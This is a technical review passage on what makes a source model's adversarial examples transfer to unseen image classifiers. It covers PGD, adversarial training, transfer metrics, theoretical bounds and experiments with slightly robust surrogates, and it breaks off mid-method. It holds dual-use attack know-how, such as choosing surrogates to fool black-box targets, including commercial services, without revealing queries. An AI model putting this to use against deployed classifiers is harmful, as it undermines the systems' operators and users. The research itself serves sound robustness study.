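# Properties of source models that predict how well their adversarial examples transfer

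## Source models, target models and how transfer is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the model is an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In one demonstration, they altered a handful of photographs that the network AlexNet had classified correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them all as ostriches.

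They also found that the altered images often fooled other networks, including networks with a different number of layers and networks trained on separate data. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker fool a model they cannot inspect. The attacker computes an adversarial example on a model they have, the source model, and submits it to the model they want to fool, the target model. Papers often call the source a "surrogate" or "substitute" and the target a "victim". The transfer rate, the share of examples made on the source that also fool the target, depends heavily on the choice of source. Researchers have tried to explain why by looking at the source's training method, when its training stopped, its architecture, its size, its accuracy and its similarity to the target. Their findings conflict in places, partly because they measured different things.

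### What the attacker knows and wants

The most realistic setting, according to *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018), is one in which the attacker cannot query the target. The attacker collects data resembling the target's training data, trains a source model on it, and attacks that model in the hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target. "Black-box attack" is a looser term, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses for an attacker who can observe the target's outputs and so can adjust each attempt based on the previous output. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out a practical advantage of avoiding queries, which is that a series of suspicious queries can reveal the attacker.

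Most image studies give the attacker more information than Demontis and colleagues do. They use source and target models trained on the same public dataset, usually ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and hide only the target's architecture and weights.

Transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose. Targeted attacks are much harder because only a few of the many directions of change that cause an error lead to the chosen one. With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target (both widely used convolutional networks), one momentum-based attack that Zhao and colleagues tested succeeded on 85.7% of images in the untargeted setting, but its targeted success rate never reached 3%.

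### Projected gradient descent

Nearly all the attacks in this literature descend from one procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label and $\theta$ the weights of the source model. The loss $L$ is large when the model does badly on the correct label. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, moving every pixel by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any pixel outside the allowed set $S$ back into it.

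The perturbation budget is the set of changes an attack may make to an input. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it caps the change to any single pixel value, for instance at 8/255 of the brightness range. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, it caps the square root of the summed squared changes, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest stay the same.

The following invented example shows one step on an image of four grey pixels. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8 levels and the step size is 3 levels.

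| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 100 | 150 | 200 | 254 |
| Input gradient of the source | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Proposed change | +3 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Brightness after projection | 103 | 147 | 203 | 255 |
| Input gradient of the target | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.03 |

Pixel 4 stops at 255 because that is the maximum pixel value. To a first approximation, the source model's loss rises by 0.06 + 0.15 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.27. If the signs stay the same, the third step would take pixel 1 to 109, and the projection would return it to 108, the highest value the budget allows.

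The attacker never sees the last row. The target's gradient has the same sign as the source's at three of the pixels and the opposite sign at pixel 2, where darkening lowers the target's loss by 0.12. The other three changes together raise it by 0.12, so the step that increased the source's loss leaves the target's unchanged. The gradient is the only part of the formula that comes from a model, and it comes from the source instead of the target. This is why theories of transfer give so much weight to gradient similarity, the agreement in direction between the two models' input gradients.

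Real images have many pixels, which helps the attacker. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$, changing each input by $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with $n$ even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, and a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions mostly cancel. The paper used this argument to derive the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. PGD takes several smaller steps.

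### Adversarial training

The same procedure serves as a defence. A standard model learns from unaltered images only. In adversarial training the developer looks for weights that do well on the worst images an attacker could make, an aim that Mądry and colleagues state as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

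The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change $\delta$ to each image $x$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the altered images with their correct labels. In practice, for each batch of images, the developer runs a few PGD steps against the current model and updates the weights on the result. The developer has to generate new examples each time because every update changes the model.

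Adversarial training produces a robust model, and the size of $S$ during training is the model's training budget. A later attack can use a different budget. For example, *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained its robust models at 2/255 and then used them to make adversarial examples at 16/255, both in $\ell_\infty$. A robust model is called slightly robust if its training budget is much smaller than the attack budget. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives its training budgets in $\ell_2$, so they can't be compared directly with those in *Defense That Attacks*.

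Adversarial training makes models more robust to adversarial examples but tends to lower their accuracy on unaltered images. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues on handwritten digits, it cut a network's error on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In tests by Awad and colleagues, the standard version of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, classified 83.80% of clean test images correctly, while the robust version classified 68.15% correctly. This accuracy gap complicates every comparison that includes robust models as targets.

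### Two measures that can disagree

Papers report transfer either as an attack success rate or as the target's accuracy under attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, define the success rate over $N$ adversarial examples as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

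that is, the share of altered images that the target $f$ misclassifies. Target accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right. On the same images the two add up to 100%, and so far nothing separates them.

The formula also counts images that the target would have misclassified without the attack. Zhao and colleagues report a PGD success rate of 22.1% against one adversarially trained target, but that target misclassified 22.2% of the same images before they were altered, so the attack did not raise its error rate. The same problem appears in the 2013 experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, where a heavily regularised linear classifier had an error of 22.7% on one set of adversarial digits and 21.2% on the unaltered digits.

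A natural correction is to count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. The corrected success rate no longer equals one minus the target's accuracy on adversarial examples, so the two measures can rank source models in opposite orders. In the invented figures below, two sources are used to attack the same two targets, whose accuracy on clean images is 90% and 60%. For simplicity, the figures assume that no attack turns a wrong answer into a right one.

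| Invented figures | Target 1 (clean 90%) | Target 2 (clean 60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, source A | 45% | 54% | 49.5% |
| Accuracy under attack, source B | 72% | 30% | 51% |
| Corrected success rate, source A | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Corrected success rate, source B | 20% | 50% | 35% |

Which source is better depends on the measure. Source A leaves the targets with lower average accuracy, but source B fools them on a larger average share of the images they originally classified correctly. The rankings differ because the second measure gives more weight to each percentage point lost by a target that started with lower accuracy.

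Two targets can end up with similar accuracy after an attack even if one lost much more accuracy than the other. When Awad and colleagues used a standard DenseNet-121 as the source, their standard ViT-B/16 target ended at 53.05% accuracy and their robust one at 54.50%. Relative to its starting accuracy, the standard target dropped by about 37% and the robust target by about 20%.

The cleanest remedy is to test only on images that every model involved classifies correctly, so that accuracy starts at 100% and the measures agree again. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses 5,000 such images, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses 500 in most of its tests. But images that every model gets right are probably easier than average. The set may also have to change whenever someone adds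 a model, which is why Li and colleagues report accuracy.

Measures of transfer also differ in whether they count examples that failed to fool the source. The "fooling rate" in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) excludes them and gives the share of examples that fooled the source and also fooled the target, out of all those that fooled the source. This favors sources that are hard to fool. If an attacker makes 1,000 examples on a robust source, 600 fool it, and 300 of those fool the target, the fooling rate is 50%. Yet the attacker has only 300 working examples from 1,000 attempts, plus any that fooled only the target. Zhang and colleagues count a transfer only when both models classify the clean image correctly and the altered one incorrectly.

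### What has to stay fixed

Results that use the same measure may still not be comparable. Wang and colleagues run untargeted attacks for 10 iterations at 16/255, while Li and colleagues run them for 100 iterations at 8/255, so nobody can attribute a difference between their results to the source models. A comparison of source models requires the following to be the same in both experiments.

- The attack algorithm. With ResNet-50 as the source and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, as the target, Wang and colleagues measured success rates of 36.5% for the plain iterative attack, 57.9% with momentum added and 84.6% for a later variant called GRA. The best algorithm also changes from one source to another, as Yu and colleagues found, so a ranking of sources under one algorithm may not survive a change to another.
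- The number of iterations, and the amount of computation within each. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peak within about 10 iterations and can then get worse, while other attacks need longer. Some attacks also average gradients over several transformed copies of the image. One of these, given 20 copies, beat an older method given a single copy by 68.62% to 65.38%; with 20 copies each, the older method scored 76.46%.
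- The loss. Attacks that disturb a network's internal features, in place of its final output, ranged from 61.8% to 97.5% in the same study, with the same source and target. Plain PGD scored 79.6%.
- The budget, including its norm and its units. Szegedy and colleagues used for each source the smallest distortion that defeated it, and this ran from 0.058 to 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The source with the largest distortion also transferred best to four of the five other models, perhaps only because its images had changed more. Software can hide the same error. Awad and colleagues found that some implementations of the network MobileNet expect pixels rescaled to run from −1 to 1, where a budget of "1" amounts to about 128 brightness levels.
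- The images, for the reasons above, and the form in which they reach the target. Wang and colleagues recommend saving them as ordinary image files first, since rounding to whole pixel values is part of any real attack.
- The target, down to the version of its weights and its preprocessing. Newer downloadable weights for the ResNet family are more robust than the old ones under the same name. When Li and colleagues restored the resizing and cropping that deployed models normally apply, average accuracy under one attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.
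- The random seed. Two sources trained by the same recipe from different random weights are different models, and Zhang and colleagues therefore average over three seeds.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers handle these demands differently, and a study's design limits what its result can show. Some start from theory. Demontis and colleagues derived an upper bound on the success of a transferred attack by treating the loss as locally linear. Zhang and colleagues derived a lower bound on the probability of transfer that depends on gradient similarity and on smoothness, meaning how little the input gradient changes as the input changes. These bounds identify quantities worth measuring, but experiments are needed to determine how much each one matters for real networks.

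The most direct experiment changes one setting in the source model's training and keeps everything else the same. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) varies only the stopping time, generating attacks from the same source at different points in its training. Any difference in transfer can then be attributed to the setting that changed, but not necessarily to a particular property of the model, because one setting usually affects several properties. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that mild adversarial training makes a source smoother but also lowers its gradient similarity to the target.

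Some experiments look for the cause of transfer in the data by training a model on a constructed dataset. In the best-known case, which *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) summarises, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network reached up to 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help predict the correct class of ordinary images, and two models that learn the same patterns could share the same weakness.

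Other researchers compare models that already exist. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by measured robustness and uses models from different points in the ranking as sources. Comparisons like this cover far more models than anyone could train for the purpose, but researchers have less control over how the models differ. Two downloaded models may differ in architecture, data and training recipe all at once, so an apparent effect of one of these on transfer may be due to another.

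Tests on deployed systems give the researcher even less control. The researcher does not know the target's architecture or training data and often cannot match its labels, which is why Zhao and colleagues warn that their success rates on Google's image-recognition service are not comparable with their other results. But only these tests put the attacker in the position described by the threat model. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) compares results from commercial cloud services with earlier laboratory conclusions. Several of those conclusions did not hold, including one about which architecture makes the best source.

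## What theory says a good source model needs

Theories of transfer begin with a small calculation. If an attacker changes an image in the way that most raises the source model's loss, how much does the target's loss rise? Call the source $F$, the target $G$ and their losses $L_F$ and $L_G$. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$,

$$L_G(x+\delta) \approx L_G(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla L_G(x)$$

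The attacker would like $\delta$ to point along $\nabla L_G$, the target's input gradient, but can compute only the source's. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the best available choice is a change of length $\epsilon$ along the source's gradient. Substituting it into the formula gives

$$\Delta L_G \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla L_G\|_2 \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis and colleagues derived this result and compared it with a direct attack on the target, for which the angle is zero and the loss rises by $\epsilon\|\nabla L_G\|_2$. The cosine, which is the gradient similarity, is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's gain that survives transfer. The length of the source's gradient has dropped out of the formula. For small changes, all that matters about the source is which way its gradient points.

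Zhang and colleagues measured a mean cosine of 0.141 between the gradients of standard ResNet-18 and VGG-16 models on CIFAR-10, which makes them nearly perpendicular, at about 82 degrees. Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and the perturbation budget is 0.5. A direct attack would raise the target's loss by 1.0, and the transferred attack would raise it by 0.141. If the target began with 90% confidence in the correct class, the direct attack would cut this to 33% and the transferred one to 78%. The transferred attack would need about seven times the budget to raise the loss by the same amount.

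A cosine of 0.141 is still far above chance, since two random directions in the 3,072 input dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.141 is also enough for attacks to work. Using PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 sources had a transfer rate of 71.4% against VGG-16. The first-order formula helps to compare sources, but it can't predict that rate.

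Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attacker uses only the signs of the source's gradient, and the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L_G \approx \epsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L_F}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial x_i}$$

In the four-pixel example given earlier, if pixel values were not capped at 255, the source's step would raise the target's loss by 0.06, compared with 0.30 for a step that followed the target's own signs.

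### Why the source's curvature matters

The first-order formula treats gradients as constant. The next term in the expansion of the target's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H_G\,\delta$, where $H_G$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. Doubling the budget doubles the first-order term but quadruples this one. The second-order term helps the attacker if the target's loss curves upwards along $\delta$ and hurts if it curves downwards.

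That term belongs to the target. The source's curvature matters for a different reason, which is that PGD recomputes the source's gradient after every step:

$$\nabla L_F(x+\delta) \approx \nabla L_F(x) + H_F\,\delta$$

If the largest eigenvalue of $H_F$ is small, the gradient hardly changes and later steps continue in roughly the original direction, but if it is large, the gradient can turn quickly. This does not hurt transfer when the target's gradient turns the same way. But the turn may also come from quirks of the source's weights, in which case the attack raises the source's loss without raising the target's.

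A random rotation of the source model's gradient rarely turns it towards the target's, because in thousands of dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. Rotating the source gradient by 60 degrees in a random direction therefore roughly halves the cosine similarity between the two gradients.

In this invented example, two source models, A and B, start with gradients 60 degrees away from the target's. The target's gradient has length 1 and stays constant, and each attack takes four steps of length 0.25. Source A's gradient keeps its direction, while source B's turns 15 degrees further from the target's at each step.

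| Step | Angle, source A | Rise in target's loss | Angle, source B | Rise in target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 0.125 | 60° | 0.125 |
| 2 | 60° | 0.125 | 75° | 0.065 |
| 3 | 60° | 0.125 | 90° | 0 |
| 4 | 60° | 0.125 | 105° | −0.065 |
| Total | | 0.5 | | 0.125 |

After two steps, source B has achieved about three quarters of source A's gain. After four steps, it has achieved only a quarter, and its last step has partly undone the earlier ones. A larger budget lets the attack move further from the original image, so a rough source can push it further off course. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency across their trained models. As the budget grew, smoothness correlated more strongly with transfer, and gradient similarity correlated less strongly.

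### Three quantities and a test of them

Demontis and colleagues proposed three measurable quantities.

- The size of the target's input gradient, $\|\nabla L_G\|$. A target with large gradients is easier to fool, whatever the source. The norm depends on the budget: an $\ell_2$ budget calls for the $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget for the sum of its absolute values.
- Gradient alignment, which is the cosine in the first-order result.
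- The variability of the source's loss landscape. To measure it, the researcher trains the source many times on different samples of the same kind of data and computes the variance of the loss at a given point.

The third quantity addresses a problem that the first-order formula leaves out. An attack that takes many steps can end on a local peak of the source's loss. If that peak would vanish when the same algorithm was trained on a different sample, the target's loss probably doesn't have it either. Zhang and colleagues connect this problem to smoothness, arguing that a smoother loss has fewer and wider peaks within the perturbation budget. However, a smooth model may still change a good deal from one training sample to the next.

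Only gradient alignment can be used to compare different kinds of model. In Demontis and colleagues' digit experiments, a weakly regularised logistic classifier had the largest input gradients of all the targets but was not the easiest to fool.

To test the theory, they trained pairs of sources with the same algorithm but different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on complicated solutions. The first task was to tell handwritten eights from nines. The target and the source learned from separate sets of 5,900 images. Pixel values lay between 0 and 1, and the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget ran up to 5. The second task was to detect Android malware from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any, because removing one might break the malware.

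Strongly regularised sources transferred better on average. The table gives the settings for the digit task and the p-values for the difference in transfer between the two sources in each pair, over ten repetitions.

| Algorithm | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation | p-value, digits | p-value, malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | C = 100 | C = 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
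| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | C = 100 | C = 1 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | C = 10 | C = 1 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ridge classifier | penalty 1 | penalty 10 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Neural network | weight decay 0 | weight decay 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.02 |

With ten repetitions, a two-sided binomial test gives a p-value below 0.01 only if the same source wins every time, and 0.02 corresponds to nine wins out of ten. The advantage was therefore very consistent, but the test does not measure how large it was. On the digits, sources trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well as those trained on all of it.

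These experiments cannot show which quantity was responsible, because stronger regularisation both lowered the variability of the sources' loss and, on average, aligned their gradients better with the targets'. The models were also small. The neural network for digits had two hidden layers of 50 units each.

Demontis and colleagues used photographs of six people to study poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data instead of the input to a finished model. Strongly and weakly regularised sources did not differ significantly, with p-values from 0.11 to 0.75, perhaps because each training set held only 300 images. In poisoning experiments on digits, the best sources were generally those whose regularisation matched the target's. The advice to regularise strongly for adversarial examples may therefore not carry over to poisoning.

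The theory also does not cover some targets. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has no input gradient, so the first two quantities are undefined for it. Adversarial examples made on other models still fooled the forests on the digit task. One tree classified an image by whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

### A lower bound on transfer

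The first-order result estimates a rise in loss, but an attacker cares about the probability of a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues (2021) proved bounds on that probability in *TRS*, using formal definitions of smoothness and gradient similarity. They call a model $\beta$-smooth if, for any two inputs and any label, its input gradients differ by at most $\beta$ times the distance between the inputs. A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother model. Their gradient similarity, $\underline{S}$, is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels.

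Transfer has the same meaning as in Zhang and colleagues' work: both models must go from a right answer to a wrong one. For an untargeted attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$, the probability of transfer is at least

$$(1-\alpha) - (\eta_F+\eta_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - c_F(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\alpha)}{\epsilon - c_G}\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
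|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Highest probability that the attack fails to fool the source |
| $\eta_F$, $\eta_G$ | Error rates of source and target on unaltered images |
| $c_F$ | Distance along the source's gradient that every successful attack on the source must cover |
| $c_G$ | Distance along the target's gradient that is enough to fool the target on any image |
| $\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$ | Penalty for misaligned gradients, which is 0 when they always point the same way |

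The source's smoothness is hidden inside $c_F$:

$$c_F = \min_{(x,y)} \frac{\min_{y'\neq y} L_F(x+\delta, y') - L_F(x,y) - \beta\epsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla L_F(x,y)\|_2}$$

The first term in the numerator is the altered image's loss under the best-scoring wrong class. The source misclassifies the image once its loss for the correct class exceeds this value, so the first two terms together are the rise in loss needed to fool it.

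1. If the attack fools the source, the source's loss has risen by at least the required amount. Curvature can supply no more than $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ of the rise. Movement along the source's gradient must supply the rest, so the change extends at least $c_F$ in that direction.
2. Two arrows of length 1 whose directions have cosine $\underline{S}$ end $\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$ apart. The change therefore extends at least $c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$ along the target's gradient.
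3. The target makes a mistake if the change extends at least $c_G$ along its gradient. Here curvature might cancel part of the rise, so $c_G$ adds $\beta\epsilon^2/2$ where $c_F$ subtracts it.
4. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, turns these distances into a probability.

The proof uses the source's smoothness only in its first step. A very curved source can be fooled by a change that barely follows its gradient, and then having a gradient similar to the target's doesn't help the change transfer. This differs from the turning gradient in the table of steps above, because the proof doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change.

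A rougher source model weakens the guarantee for both targeted and untargeted attacks, but the constants are easy to misread because their signs differ between the two bounds. A larger $c_F$ lowers the bound for targeted attacks, where $c_F$ is a maximum that includes $+\beta\epsilon^2/2$, and raises the bound for untargeted attacks.

Yang and colleagues use one $\beta$ for both models. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a local measure for each model, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives at an image. They average this over a dataset to measure smoothness, but their theorem uses its highest value over the data distribution. They also take the lowest cosine over the data distribution instead of over all possible inputs. These quantities are closer to what a researcher can measure, and they separate the source's contribution from the target's. However, the proof needs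 a limit on curvature all the way from the original image to the altered one, and altered images may lie outside the data distribution. The local version therefore relies on curvature staying similar along that path.

### Limits of the bounds

The lower bound is too loose to predict a transfer rate. Suppose that both models classify every unaltered image correctly and that the attack always fools the source. The bound then simplifies to

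$$\frac{c_F - c_G - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}}{\epsilon - c_G}$$

If source and target are the same model, every example transfers, so the true probability is 1. But the proof computes $c_F$ by taking a minimum over images and subtracting a curvature allowance, and $c_G$ by taking a maximum and adding one. So $c_F$ cannot exceed $c_G$ for a single model, and the bound is zero or negative. The bound becomes positive only if the distance guaranteed in step 2 exceeds $c_G$, and then the first three steps already prove that every example transfers.

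Some of this slack comes from Step 2. At the cosine Zhang and colleagues measured, a change of length $\epsilon$ exactly along the source's gradient extends $0.141\epsilon$ along the target's. Step 2 guarantees only $\epsilon - 1.31\epsilon = -0.31\epsilon$, which allows the change to point away from the target's gradient. The theorem also uses the lowest cosine, which is below the mean unless every image has the same cosine.

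Both papers summarise the bound as $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline{S}}$, with $C$ and $k$ positive, and conclude that transfer improves with gradient similarity. This is a sensible conclusion because the bound rises with similarity, but the bound only guarantees a minimum transfer rate. The actual rate can change while the bound stays below zero and therefore guarantees nothing.

Smoothness has a less obvious role than the lower bound alone suggests. Yang and colleagues also proved an upper bound:

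$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{(1+\overline{S})/2}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on unaltered images, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that either model gives to a wrong label, $B$ limits the length of their gradients, and $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine between them. The bound holds only for budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive. Smoother models have a smaller $\beta$, which enlarges the denominator and so lowers the upper bound on transfer.

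Smoothness therefore raises the lower bound on transfer and reduces the upper bound. The smoother the models, the better the angle between their gradients at the original image represents the rest of the region the attack can reach. Smoothness therefore favours transfer when the gradients are similar and hinders it when they are perpendicular. This is why Yang and colleagues could use smoothness as a defence while Zhang and colleagues look for it in a source model.

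The defence is an ensemble, a group of models that predict together, trained with one penalty that makes its members smooth and another that makes their gradients perpendicular. On CIFAR-10, under a direct PGD attack with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, an ensemble trained with only the penalty on gradient similarity had 0.0% accuracy. Adding the smoothness penalty raised this to 50.5%. However, the smoothness penalty shrinks the gradients around each training image, which makes each model harder to fool by itself, so reduced transfer may explain only part of the improvement.

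The lower bound also takes the attack's success probability on the source, $1-\alpha$, as given, without modeling how the source's training affects it. The error rates enter the bound partly because the definition of transfer excludes any image that either model misclassified before the attack. This exclusion alone weakens the guarantee for a less accurate source, even if its adversarial examples are just as effective.

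Yang and colleagues give another bound, for two-class problems, that doesn't use gradients, but it guarantees no transfer when the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. The bound relies on the fact that accurate classifiers agree on most ordinary images. If adversarial examples were distributed almost like ordinary images, the classifiers would agree on most of those too, and an example that fooled one would usually fool the other. Attacks that preserve the correct label make the two distributions too different for this. For example, if a source has a 5% error rate on ordinary images and gets 95% of the altered ones wrong, the distributions must differ by at least 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a target of the same accuracy, the guaranteed success rate is then at most 0.95 − 0.10 − 0.90, which is below zero.

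The main practical difficulty for an attacker is that measuring gradient similarity requires the target's gradients, whereas measuring smoothness requires only the source model. Zhang and colleagues work around this by comparing the gradients of their own models under different training methods and favouring methods whose gradients agree with many others. They justify this with the triangle inequality for angles, but the inequality guarantees little at the angles involved. If a source's gradient is 30 degrees from a stand-in model's, and the stand-in's is 82 degrees from the target's, the angle between source and target can be anything from 52 to 112 degrees. The evidence for the method is mainly experimental, and Zhang and colleagues' later measurements against VGG-16 broadly supported it.

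## Experiments with mild adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a source model smoother but can also make its gradients less aligned with the target's, so theory alone cannot predict whether it improves transfer. Researchers can measure the effect by training the same network with different perturbation budgets and attacking the same targets from each version.

### The first curves, on CIFAR-10

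Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, ran this experiment with ResNet sources. They attacked six standard convolutional networks with 100 steps of plain PGD and an $\ell_2$ attack budget of 2. The best source had a training budget of about 1/16, which is 32 times smaller than the attack budget.

For untargeted attacks, the gain was slight and appeared only at training budgets up to about 1/8. For targeted attacks it was much larger, because the standard source had been largely ineffective. A targeted attack transfers only if the same changes move an image towards one particular class in both the source and target models. Springer and colleagues had expected robust models to be better sources for such attacks because they hypothesised that different networks share robust features more than non-robust ones. Smaller ResNets trained on a nine-class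 version of ImageNet gave similar curves.

### Targeted attacks on ImageNet

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, the same researchers (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) moved to full-size images and a stronger attack. They used existing ResNet-50 models with ten $\ell_2$ training budgets from 0 to 5. They drew 1,000 ImageNet images, each from a different class, and assigned each image a different wrong class as its target. The attack ran for 300 iterations with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. It used momentum, smoothed the gradient, and randomly resized, cropped and flipped the image at each step.

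The useful training budgets are much smaller than the attack's budget. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each pixel value by about 0.07 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The attack could change every value by 16 on that scale, an $\ell_2$ length of about 24.

The table shows targeted success rates for an attack that maximises the chosen class's logit, the model's raw score for that class before it converts scores to probabilities.

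| Target | Standard source | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| NASNetLarge | 60.3% | 81.6% | 58.3% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Average of eight convolutional targets | 43.2% | 72.6% | 57.4% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The last two targets are transformers, which have a very different architecture from the source. CLIP was also trained on a different task, matching images with written descriptions, and it classifies an image by finding the class name that fits best. Attacks from the standard ResNet-50 almost never worked on CLIP.

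Changing the source helped more than changing the attack's loss. The standard source averaged 12.8% on the eight convolutional targets with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and 43.2% with the logit loss. The source trained at 0.1 averaged 53.5% with cross-entropy, and this combination beat the standard source with the logit loss on all ten targets that Springer and colleagues compared.

The best training budget also depends on the loss, so the peak at 0.1 is not due to the source model alone. With cross-entropy, the average rose again to 61.2% at a training budget of 1, whereas with the logit loss it fell.

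Springer and colleagues also found gains for untargeted success on ImageNet, but they measured it by rescoring the targeted examples and counting any wrong answer as a success. An attack designed to be untargeted might give a different curve. On CIFAR-10, they found smaller gains for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Why the best training budget depends on the target

Training the source with a budget of 1 helped least against the targets that the standard source already fooled most often. The standard source had its highest success rates on DenseNet-121 and NASNetLarge, the only two of the ten targets on which the source trained at 1 did worse than the standard one. The standard source had its lowest success rates on ViT and CLIP, the only two on which the source trained at 1 did better than the one trained at 0.1.

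A likely explanation is that DenseNet-121 shares many fragile patterns with a standard ResNet-50. A little adversarial training makes the source smoother and leaves most of those patterns in place, but more training removes patterns that helped the attack. A standard ResNet-50 shares few such patterns with a transformer, so further training does less to weaken attacks on transformers.

The gains differ partly because a success rate of 0.4% has more room to rise than one of 77.9%. But this cannot explain why DenseNet-121's rate fell below its starting point.

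An attacker who does not know the target's architecture has to compromise on the training budget. In these results, a budget of 0.1 is the better choice if the target is probably convolutional, 1 is better against CLIP, and the two are nearly equal against ViT.

### Do whole internal representations transfer?

A targeted attack could transfer because two networks share many features or because they share a few that are very easy to manipulate. To find out which, Springer and colleagues attacked the representation layer, which is the last layer before classification and outputs a long list of feature values.

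They took 10 images as goals and 990 others as starting points. For every pairing of a starting image $y_0$ with a goal $x$, they looked for the change that brought the two representations closest together in the source:

$$\delta = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255}{\arg\min}\ \left\|F^{\mathrm{rep}}(x) - F^{\mathrm{rep}}(y_0+\delta)\right\|_2$$

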